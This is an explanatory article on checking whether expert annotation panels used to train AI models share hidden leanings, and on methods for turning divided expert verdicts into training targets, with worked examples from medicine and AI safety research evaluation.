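A developer that relies on one panel's idea of good behaviour will want to know whether another panel would disagree. Tests that use only the original panel can reveal carelessness, unstable opinions and rival schools among its members, but not a leaning that every member shares. The developer needs a second panel to find a shared leaning, and evidence other than experts' opinions to find a mistake that the whole profession makes.

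### Asking the same experts again

The easiest test is to mix some old items back into the experts' work once they have forgotten them. The eye doctors in Guan and colleagues' study matched their own earlier grades much more often than one another's, so they probably had lasting differences of opinion. The pathologists who disagreed about atypia were almost as inconsistent with their own earlier readings as with one another's.

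Published data rarely include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two collections of ratings, neither from professional experts. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they found 44 cases of one person giving an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference.

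In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests were. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared the scores given to requests with similar meanings. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to much the same request in different words.

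This inconsistency didn't average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Personal traits such as age and politics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency without repeating items.

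The removal may not have improved the verdicts. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so keeping consistent people can favor those who score near one end of the scale, usually the top if most of the requests are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model. But nearly a fifth of the verdicts depended on whom they kept, and a developer would want to know that before training on them.

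Repeat ratings can't detect a stable misunderstanding. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate consistently, and so will a panel of doctors who all distrust the same drug.

Working conditions could also affect both of a person's ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer different answers, perhaps more emotionally validating ones, but they have no data yet. Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two answers half the time and stressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If half of the labels come from stressed raters, the comforting answer is chosen 60% of the time, however many raters the developer hires.

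To find such an effect, a developer would have to change the conditions between the two ratings. The doctors who scored the Chinese health assistant looked for faults because their team leader sent scores back when too many were full marks. They could score some of the same answers again without that pressure, and the difference between the two sets of scores would show how much the company's rule had affected their judgment.

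### Looking for one answer key

A developer can also ask whether a panel's members all seem to be working from the same set of answers. The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder developed a way to test this, now called cultural consensus theory, in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). They wanted to find out what a community believes without knowing the answers in advance.

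The theory assumes that everyone in a group draws on one answer key and answers without consulting the others. Each person has a competence, D, which is the probability that they know the key's answer to a question. When they don't know it, they guess. On yes-or-no questions, two people always match if both know the answer and match half the time otherwise:

match rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Doubling the rate at which two experts match and subtracting 1 gives D₁D₂, the product of their competences. Suppose doctors A and B match on 86% of questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared, 0.81. So A's competence is 0.9, B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.6. A researcher can calculate these competences without knowing any correct answers, and can then give A's votes more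 weight when reconstructing the answer key.

With more people, the match rates may not fit any single key. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds a few patterns that together explain the match rates and measures the size of each. If the group shares one key, one pattern should dominate, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least three times as large as the next. In one of the original examples, women in a Guatemalan city largely shared a key for whether an illness is contagious, but not for whether it calls for a "hot" or "cold" remedy.

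In the earlier example, two schools of doctors agreed on 60 questions and gave opposite answers to the other 40. If a panel has five doctors from each school, the largest pattern is only 1.5 times the size of the next, so the test correctly rejects the idea that the whole panel shares one key. But if the company has already screened out the second school, the remaining doctors fit one key perfectly. A doctor from the second school who then joined the panel would get a competence of only 0.2, even if her answers were better, because "competence" here means closeness to the group's key.

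The rule of thumb can also miss a split when both sides are present. The two imaginary panels that judged advice about headaches agreed on 80 answers and gave opposite verdicts on the 20 borderline ones. If each panel had five doctors and a researcher pooled all ten, the largest pattern would be four times the size of the next, so the group would pass. Testing the 20 borderline answers separately would expose the split, because no single answer key could give all ten doctors a positive competence.

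Leniency can cause a different error. Two physicians who passed responses at random without reading them, at HealthBench's overall rate of 77%, would agree on about 65% of them. The formula would give each a competence of 0.54. Later versions of the theory correct for this by estimating how readily each person says yes.

### Comparing agreement within and between panels

A second panel allows a more direct test. Suppose two panels of five doctors grade the same 200 chatbot answers pass or fail, with every doctor working alone. Two doctors from the same panel agree on 92% of answers, and two from different panels agree on 74%.

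The 18-point gap could come from how the ten doctors happened to fall into two groups. To test this, a researcher can divide them into two groups of five in every possible way and calculate the gap each time. For simplicity, the table assumes that every pair from the same panel agrees on exactly 92% of answers and every pair from different panels on exactly 74%.

| Groups | Number of ways | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups | Gap |
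|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real panels | 1 | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| One doctor from each panel changes places | 25 | 84.8% | 79.8% | 5 points |
| Two doctors from each panel change places | 100 | 81.2% | 82.6% | −1.4 points |

Of the 126 divisions, only the real one has a gap as large as 18 points. If panel membership made no difference, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Panels of three would be too small for this test, because six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, and the real division would have the largest gap by luck one time in ten.

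The agreement rates also give a rough estimate of how many targets would change. Suppose each doctor departs from her panel's usual view at random on about 4% of answers. Two doctors whose panels hold the same view of an answer will agree on it 92% of the time, and two whose panels hold opposite views will agree 8% of the time. For doctors from different panels to agree on 74% of answers overall, the panels must hold opposite views on about 21% of them. A developer that hired only one panel would see 92% agreement and train on about 43 verdicts out of 200 that the other panel would reverse.

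The developer can save money by giving the second panel only a sample of the work. The sample must include plenty of items on which the first panel was unanimous, because a consensus peculiar to that panel is by definition something its members agree on. Sending only the disputed items, as companies often do when they ask a senior expert to settle disagreements, would miss it.

The comparison should use the ratings that experts gave before any discussion, because discussion can create agreement. Comparing the gap between panels before and after discussion helps to find its cause. If the gap already exists in the private ratings, the developer probably recruited different kinds of experts for each panel or told them different things. If it appears only afterwards, the discussions probably created it.

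The leanings the test can find depend on how the developer recruits the second panel. A panel from the same supplier may share the first panel's habits. Testing a model on annotators it hasn't trained on has the same weakness. A panel with different specialties will probably disagree more with the first, but the developer has to decide whether the two panels are equally qualified. The RAND replications avoided that decision by drawing their panels at random from the same nominees.

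Even a large gap between two panels doesn't show which one is unusual. If a third panel agrees with the second, the first is more likely to be the unusual one. The first panel could still be right, and all three could be wrong even if they agree.

### How many raters a comparison needs

Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is enough to tell a better model from a worse one. Its main dataset, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people judged for safety.

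The researchers simulated a model whose judgments resembled those of the raters, and a second model with the same judgments except that 30% were randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest set of ratings that would reliably show the first model to be better. One version drew new raters for every conversation. A more realistic version kept the same raters throughout, so a rater who found most things unsafe would affect every conversation.

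When the simulation included each rater's habits, the best use of the money for measuring how closely each model matched the spread of human opinion changed from 25 conversations with 40 raters each to 10 conversations with 100 raters each. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings. The researchers tried no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number could be higher. For a collection of social media comments, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the total rose from 500 ratings to 1,000.

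Adding raters helps because a person's habits don't cancel out when that person rates more items, as in the earlier formula for a panel's error.

The right number of ratings per item also depends on what the developer wants to measure. When Pandita and colleagues scored the models on whether they matched the most common verdict on each social media comment, one rating per comment was most efficient. Overcoming the raters' habits still raised the total from 500 ratings to 2,500, and so took far more comments. A developer may therefore do better with more items if it cares only about the most common verdict, but it needs more raters if it wants to know how opinion divides.

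These figures can't be used to work out how many doctors a medical panel needs. The raters weren't judging professional work, and the comparison measured which model resembled them more, not whether they were right. A hundred doctors from one hospital could meet the required number and still share that hospital's leaning.

In another simulation, Pandita and colleagues had different groups of raters rate different batches of comments, and the differences between groups increased the number of ratings needed. Suppose a developer sends heart questions to one panel and skin questions to another, and the heart panel gives lower grades. The developer can't tell whether that panel is stricter or the heart answers are worse unless both panels grade some of the same answers.

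### Checking against something other than experts' opinions

If a whole profession has learned the same mistake, hiring more panels won't reveal it. For example, radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than White patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. This could suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

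Pierson and colleagues tested this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a neural network on X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to correspond to something visible in the X-ray that the standard grading scale leaves out. A second panel using the same scale would have left it out too.

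More than half of the gap remained unexplained. A network can also sometimes identify a patient's race from an X-ray, so a researcher has to check that its predictions reflect the knee itself. One way is to test whether the network can predict which of a patient's two knees hurts more, since race is the same for both.

Patients' reports are good evidence about pain, because nobody else can feel it, but poor evidence about whether a drug is safe. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to give answers that comfort patients at the time but don't help them later. A developer who replaces a panel's verdict with an outcome still has to decide which outcome matters and how long to wait for it.

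Biopsies avoid some of these problems because they can show whether a suspicious area on a scan is cancer. But doctors usually order them only for patients with worrying scans. Suppose a panel reads 1,000 scans and flags 100, and biopsies of those patients find 60 cancers. The developer learns that 40 flags were false alarms. If the panel overlooked another 20 cancers, the biopsies won't reveal them, and the developer may have to wait years for those patients' diagnoses. Pathologists also have to interpret the biopsies, so for a diagnosis such as atypia, the developer still relies on experts who disagree.

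Another approach is to try the finished model in the workplace. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf watched managers at a large US hospital evaluate five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

The managers came to think the labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not how the experts work when unsure. For example, a radiologist who can't interpret an image may look at an older one or call the doctor who ordered the new one. The researchers call the conclusions "know-what" and the working methods "know-how". A tool trained only on the conclusions can match the labels and still be of little use when a radiologist would have looked for more information.

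Those tools are old now, but a doctor who grades a chatbot from a transcript has the same difficulty, since she can't examine the patient or ask another question. A workplace trial can reveal this problem, but it has a local bias too, because the staff of one hospital are a small group of experts and may reject a tool because it doesn't suit their routines.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

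A panel's mistakes are particularly hard to tell from a model's when no outcome is available. Much AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems that don't exist yet, so developers have few results to compare experts' opinions with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for such research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Baig and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, each working alone for about six minutes. They then discussed it in pairs for about four minutes and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.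 This left 92 pairs, each with a label from a single researcher.

The researchers checked the labels against scores from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, which is a small version of comparing panels. Across all levels of confidence, discussion alone didn't improve agreement with these outsiders, which was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards, about what guessing would produce. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Requiring a large difference in score raised it further, to about 77% on the final pairs.

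The ten researchers came from one fellowship program and one research center, so the 77% could include leanings common to those places. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to attribute 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views about what makes a proposal valuable. Rereading can correct the misreadings, but another group of researchers might have different expectations and values.

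The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 scoring highest. Guessing would give 50%. If a new model scored below 50% despite being stronger than these at most other tasks, its result could be taken as a sign that the labels are peculiar to the ten researchers.

Luck is a simpler explanation for a score below 50% unless the score is very low. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be 45%. Luck becomes an unlikely explanation only below about 40%. The threshold should be even lower than that, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, some of them as many as ten times, so misjudging one proposal can make a model get several pairs wrong.

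The best and worst of 19 independent guessers should score about 60% and 40%, almost exactly the range of the real scores. Fable 5 may have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort reasoning, but that is a difference of only 11 pairs. The researchers' 77% is much too far above chance to be luck. Most of the models clearly failed to predict this panel's preferences, though nobody can rank them reliably.

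Unrepresentative labels can't easily explain a score that is truly below chance. Suppose a model picks the proposal that most safety researchers would prefer 60% of the time, and the panel's label matches that wider preference 77% of the time. If the panel's departures from that preference are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model will score about 55% against the panel's labels. Less representative labels would bring the score closer to 50%, but would push it below 50% only if they disagreed with the wider preference more often than they agreed with it. Otherwise, a score below 50% means that the model tends to favor what the panel dislikes.

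Baig and colleagues found a bias that could have this effect. They told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often relied on the question anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. If this bias led a model to get only 5 of those 18 pairs right and it guessed on the other 74, it would score about 46%. That score would reflect the model's failure to follow the instructions and would be little evidence about whether the panel's preferences were unusual.

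A second panel from other organisations could help decide between these explanations. Suppose it reversed 21 of the 92 labels. Only those 21 pairs could make the model's scores against the two panels differ. If the model matched the second panel on at least 15 of them, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, the first panel's idiosyncrasies would probably be part of the reason for the model's low score. With exactly 15 matches, a model that had scored 45% against the first panel would score 55% against the second. If the model scored equally badly against both, its preferences would probably differ from those of the field.

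Other tests of research judgment avoid hired panels' preferences, but they measure different skills. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently their choice of experiments led to a good result. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing power, though the margin of error was wide. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose new work, then compared the proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Publications reflect the judgment of many more people than a panel of ten, but they also reflect what was fashionable.

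The most direct check for TASTE would be to carry out the proposals. They were modeled on human-written projects meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, all 50 would take at least 200 person-months and up to $3 million in computing. Someone would then have to judge which findings mattered most for the safety of systems that don't exist yet.

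## Ways of turning divided verdicts into a training target

After confirming that its experts disagree, a developer has to choose what the model should learn. Suppose five doctors read a patient's message about a new symptom. Three say "refer urgently" and two say "routine", meaning an ordinary appointment is enough. The developer can turn these verdicts into several targets.

| Method | Target | What decides it |
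|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Refer urgently | The number of doctors on each side |
| Soft label | 0.6 for referral, 0.4 for routine | The share of doctors on each side |
| Senior adjudicator | Either answer | One person's judgment |
| Reliability weighting | 0.04 for referral, 0.96 for routine | An estimate of each doctor's accuracy |

The last row assumes that the three doctors are each right 60% of the time and the other two 90% of the time.

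### Majority vote

Taking the majority vote is easy and removes many careless mistakes. But it gives a 3–2 split the same label as a unanimous verdict, and the label can depend on who was on the panel. If 60% of the profession would refer a patient, a random panel of five would vote for referral only 68% of the time. The other 32% of panels would train the model to say "routine".

Rotating the doctors can also make the labels contradictory. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that when different people label different texts, two texts with the same offensive phrase can get opposite majority labels. In the same way, two patients with the same symptom could get opposite labels because different doctors read their messages. Each doctor may have been perfectly consistent, but the model would be trained on contradictory labels with nothing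 to explain the difference. Even when everyone grades every case, as the Glasgow consultants did, the result can depend heavily on whose votes count.

### Weighting doctors by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to give more weight to more reliable people. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors.

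In the example, if the patient needs an urgent referral, then the three doctors are right and the two are wrong. The probability of that pattern is 0.6³ × 0.1², or 0.00216. If the patient doesn't need one, the probability of the same five verdicts is 0.4³ × 0.9², or 0.05184. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the patient needs an urgent referral is

0.00216 / (0.00216 + 0.05184) = 0.04

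The two doctors outweigh the three because both would be wrong only 1% of the time, while three people who do little better than a coin toss often make the same mistake by chance.

The developer doesn't know these accuracies at the start. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos for signs such as boredom and confusion, describes how to estimate them:

1. Use everyone's labels to guess the correct answer to each case.
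2. Calculate how often each person departs from those answers.
3. Guess the answers again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until a stopping rule applies.

The loop works because reliable people agree more often. If their mistakes are independent, two doctors who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases, while two who are each right 60% of the time will agree on only 52%. Over many cases, the method can find the better doctors without being given any correct answers, much as cultural consensus theory does. The full version estimates separate error rates for each verdict, so it can also identify a doctor who refers patients too readily.

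When its assumptions hold, the method can beat majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators, five of them expert and seven mediocre. With three labels per item, it recovered 88.7% of the correct answers, and majority vote recovered 85.4%. When the annotators' error rates depended on the correct answer, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%.

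*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) builds the weighting into fine-tuning. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and estimates each annotator's share of guessing while training the model. This works even when every item has only one label and voting is impossible. On three sets of crowdworkers' labels, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. But the researchers deliberately combined the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. In one set, workers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 98%. Licensed doctors probably differ much less, so the gain for a medical model is likely to be smaller.

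### Why reliability weighting can punish the better doctors

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that, given the correct answer, doctors make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose instead that three of the five doctors trained at a hospital that taught them to refer patients with a certain harmless symptom. Of 100 patients, 30 have the symptom. Those three doctors refer all 30, the other two refer none of them, and all five agree about the remaining 70.

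If the loop starts from the majority vote, it marks the two doctors wrong on all 30 cases, even though they were right about every patient. It then estimates their accuracy at 70% and that of the other three at 100%. The next round gives the three even more weight, so the method never stops rating the two as unreliable.

The weighted method can do more harm than a plain vote. Suppose the three make a few errors on other cases, so their estimated accuracy is 95%, while the two dissenters' is 70%. In a new case, one of the three sides with the dissenters, making the vote 3–2 for "routine", which is the right answer. A majority vote would choose it, but the weighted method gives "refer urgently" a probability of 78%.

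*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method's reliance on agreement "a popularity contest for labels". *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies the method to language models' judgments of whether claims were true, and warns that it can count agreement on a false claim as evidence for that claim. REALM has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned the majority's leaning will treat the dissenters' labels as guesses.

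A developer can reduce this risk by including cases whose outcomes are known, for example from a later scan, and counting each doctor's mistakes on them. The developer then doesn't have to assume that the majority is usually right.

### Settling disputes by discussion

Adjudication settles a disagreement by a further decision. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) studied it using photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. After discussion, they classed 210 photographs as moderate disease or worse. A majority vote of their initial grades would have missed 25 of these (11.9%) and recorded 22 of the 25 as having no disease.

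Many of the disagreements were about things one doctor could point out to another. The researchers compared the specialists' final grades with the majority vote of three general eye doctors. A specialist attributed 36% of the differences to overlooked microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% to artifacts, such as dust on the lens, that looked like disease.

The discussions also led the specialists to define the grades more precisely. Beforehand, they had sometimes disagreed about whether a photograph with many small bleeds showed moderate or severe disease. When looking for signs of swelling in the center of the retina, some had also searched a wider area than the protocol specified.

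Discussing every image would take a lot of work, but Krause and colleagues did so for only 0.22% of the images they used to develop their network. They used these images to choose settings such as resolution, and trained the network on the rest. When they tested the network against majority grades, sharper images seemed to improve its detection of mild or worse disease by less than 1%. When they used the specialists' agreed grades instead, its score rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect, a useful improvement that was barely visible with the majority grades.

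The 11.9% figure compares three people's vote with their own later consensus, so it can't show how often the discussion corrected a mistake and how often a persuasive specialist won the others over. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication groups, which would help separate the two.

### Giving the last word to one person

A developer can save time by asking one senior expert to break ties. Krause and colleagues describe this as a separate method but did not test it, so their results don't show that it works as well as discussion.

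The objection to adjudication is that one person decides every disputed case. If a panel disagrees on 22.5% of cases, as the HealthBench physicians did, the adjudicator alone decides more than a fifth of the targets. In the study of French court decisions, one researcher decided a third of the pairs. If the adjudicator in the referral example prefers caution, the model will learn that preference in the cases where the other doctors disagreed and so gave it the least guidance.

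In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested whether adjudicators agree with one another. Annotators looked for errors in sections of chatbots' answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudicators, mostly because the annotators disagreed or because GPT-5 had flagged an error that the annotators missed. Pairs of medical experts judged some sections and agreed on 81% of them, but their alpha was only 0.05.

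Alpha was so low partly because of the prevalence problem. Both experts found an error in 90 of the 114 sections, and both found none in only two. Still, they disagreed about the other 22, so a different adjudicator could have reversed the label on about a fifth of the sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers agreed with each other on only about 73% of sections. Cecil and Freedman conclude that a single adjudicator's judgment shouldn't be treated as definitive.

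Perfect agreement between an expert and an adjudicator can depend on which expert the developer happened to hire. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests AI systems that help plan cancer treatment, one oncologist agreed with the reference label on all 50 cases and another on 34. The difference may be that the first applied the study's definitions strictly and the second relied on normal clinical practice. A developer who had hired only the first would have had no reason to doubt the labels.

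### Rewriting the instructions

Sometimes the developer can remove the disagreement by asking the doctors what they assumed. If the three pictured a 70-year-old and the two pictured a 25-year-old, the developer should specify the patient's age. If some took "urgently" to mean today and others within two weeks, it should define the word.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) built an AI model for legal, tax and journalistic work at the information company Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson*, they advise developers to match experts to their narrow specialties and check the draft instructions for common faults, such as undefined terms, before the experts begin most of their work. They cite a survey in which 77% of published guidelines had at least one such fault.

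The experts then independently label a trial batch that includes many difficult cases. They discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions before labeling the full set. Afterwards they discuss only the cases they still disagree on, and a neutral expert settles any deadlock. The trial labels also give the developer a record of how far the experts agreed before discussion could influence them.

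Language models can help find gaps in labeling instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a project in which two education experts sorted tutors' remarks into 29 types of teaching move. The experts spent six months improving their instructions. The researchers had six language models label 6,595 new remarks using the earliest version of those instructions. They picked remarks on which the models disagreed and asked each expert to label 60 of them and explain the labels, which took each expert just under three hours. Another language model used the explanations to rewrite the instructions.

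| Instructions the models followed | Match with the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Rewritten using experts' answers to questions | 60.5% |
| Rewritten using experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

The language model achieved nothing without the experts' input, but the same two experts had also produced the labels used for scoring. The study therefore shows an efficient way to teach a model two people's judgment, including any peculiarities they share. The procedure can also miss an instruction that all six models misread in the same way, because such cases never reach the experts.

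*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) used disagreements between people and models to find unclear items in a checklist for judging research. Rewriting those items raised agreement. But *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) warns that rewriting instructions can make some labels worse, and that no standard procedure exists for checking the new version.

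A more specific rule can also raise agreement merely by deciding the disputed cases in advance. Before adopting a rule like "refer anyone whose symptom has lasted three weeks", a developer could ask doctors who didn't write it if they would accept it.

### Soft labels

Other methods leave the disagreement in the training data. A soft label gives the model the proportions instead of a single answer. If p is the probability that the model assigns to "refer urgently", the penalty for a 3–2 split is

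−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

If three of five experts choose referral, the target can be set to 0.6. The cross-entropy penalty is then smallest when the model gives referral a probability of 0.6. The penalty at that probability is 0.67, compared with 1.85 for a model that is 99% sure of referral. Training on the five verdicts as separate examples has the same effect because their average penalty is the same, so a developer can keep the split by not combining the labels.

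Soft labels can help even when most items have a right answer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to predict the spread of annotators' labels as an extra task improved its performance on tasks such as identifying parts of speech.

But the 0.6 from a 3–2 split is only a rough estimate of what doctors in general would say. If the five doctors were chosen at random, the share of the profession favoring referral could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The model can pool evidence from similar cases, which reduces this random error but not a leaning that the whole panel shares. The 0.6 also doesn't mean that the patient has a 60% chance of being seriously ill.

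A later stage of training can also erase the split. A reward model that fits a 60–40 preference will score the preferred answer only about 0.4 points higher. As in the wound example, GRPO can then push the model toward that answer as strongly as if the doctors had been unanimous. A developer who wants to keep the strength of a preference needs to check every stage that uses it.

### A model of each expert

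A soft label doesn't show who disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept this information by giving a model a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs share one representation of the text, so the model learns most of the task from everyone's labels and each person's habits from that person's labels. Such a model could predict that doctors A, B and C would refer a new patient and that D and E wouldn't.

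A model trained to predict each annotator's verdict was tested on hate speech and six emotions. On all seven tasks, it predicted the majority's verdict as well as or better than a model trained only on majority labels. Differences among its predicted verdicts also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. A health chatbot could use these differences to decide when a person should review its answer.

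The method needs many labels from each person. In the hate speech data, the 18 annotators labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. At two and a half minutes per medical question, a doctor would need 200 hours to label that many.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of models needed by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modeling each group. On subjective language tasks, this did better than both majority vote and separate models of individuals. It could suit a profession with two schools of thought, since five doctors could share two models. Developers would still need to test it on medical or legal judgments.

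### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual verdicts, the developer can choose whose verdicts count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer specify a jury, such as six men and six women. For each new item, the system fills the seats with annotators who match the description and predicts how each would vote. It repeats this with other matching annotators and combines the results into a verdict.

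The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many seats for non-White people as juries drawn in proportion to the dataset would have had. These juries changed 14% of the system's verdicts. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

Suppose every specialist would refer the patient and every family doctor would say "routine". A jury of seven specialists and five family doctors would vote to refer, but replacing two of the specialists with family doctors would reverse the verdict. The developer can see that its choice of jury decided the case, though the method can't show which jury was right.

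Jury learning can rebalance the influence of different groups of labelers, but a jury can contain only the kinds of people who labeled the data. If all five doctors trained at the same hospital, no jury would represent doctors who trained elsewhere.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) developed a successor that uses different parts of a network for its predictions depending on the annotator's background. They tested it on five datasets, including one of ratings of communication between doctors and patients. No method was best on every dataset. The new model did especially well where annotators disagreed a lot and their backgrounds helped predict their ratings. On a set of safety judgments, where background predicted little, a language model that relied mainly on the text did better.

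For a panel of doctors, the useful background may be their specialty or training rather than their age or sex. A developer would need to record these details before the doctors start work.

### Dropping unreliable criteria

When the target is a rubric, the developer can remove criteria that produce unreliable scores. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and an automated judge scores each answer five times on every criterion.

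If one answer passes a criterion five times out of five and another passes zero times, the criterion shows a stable difference between them. If most answers pass two or three times, the differences are probably noise. The method calculates

reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

where K is the number of times the judge marks each answer and φ is the correlation between repeated marks of the same answer. It keeps a criterion if the reliability is likely enough to be at least one half. With five marks, this means that φ must be at least 1/6. The developer can also protect a criterion on principle, and the method keeps criteria when it has too little evidence to decide.

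More than 40% of the signals from HealthBench's criteria were unstable during training. Removing unreliable criteria from training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%.

The method measures whether one automated judge marks consistently, not whether doctors agree. If the judge gave "advises urgent referral" the same mark every time, the method would keep that criterion even though two of the five doctors reject it.

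A developer could adapt the calculation by replacing the judge's repeated marks with marks from different doctors, but dropping every criterion they dispute would be risky. Without the criterion about referral, the rubric would no longer score the most important part of the answer, and training would favor whichever advice happened to score well on the remaining criteria. If doctors dispute an important criterion, it is better to replace it with one they can all accept, such as "explains which signs mean the patient should seek care today".

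### Telling the user that experts differ

The model can also tell the user that experts disagree. In the referral example, it could explain that some doctors would want to see the patient within days and others would wait, give the main reason for each view, and say which new symptoms would settle the matter. The developer could write such answers as training examples or reward them through a rubric.

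The reasons behind each verdict are probably more useful than a percentage alone. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people secretly played the part of an AI system. Users who saw arguments for competing options reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves. A figure of 60% would also suggest more precision than five doctors' opinions can justify.

The developer should reward these explanations only when experts disagree. If a rubric always gives points for mentioning another view, the model will learn to hedge about everything, as InstructGPT did when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Training therefore also needs unanimous cases, in which the model loses points for inventing a dispute.

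Asking the patient a question would often help them more than reporting the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the HealthBench physicians were about twice as likely to disagree when a conversation had missing information or ambiguous wording. If knowing the patient's age would resolve the disagreement, the model should ask for it.

### When the dissent is a mistake

Soft labels preserve dissent even when it is wrong, and a clinician still has to choose one course of action. In Krause and colleagues' study, retina specialists individually missed between 18% and 26% of the photographs they later agreed showed moderate disease or worse. If two of three specialists overlook a small bleed, a soft label trains the model to give the photograph a one-third chance of showing disease, even though all three would recognise the bleed once someone pointed it out.

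The majority can be mistaken too. Cecil and Freedman built a reference standard from the sections on which their first annotators agreed and medical experts' rulings on the disputed ones. Measured against this standard, individual annotators found only 21% of the errors, but 87% of their flags were correct. A majority vote would often have removed a correct flag because the other annotators had missed the error. The medical experts saw the annotators' comments, which may have influenced their rulings, but the result still suggests that one person who spots an error can deserve more weight than several who don't.

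For mistakes like these, the developer should show the experts what they missed and correct the label. Keeping every initial verdict as a legitimate perspective would make the model worse.

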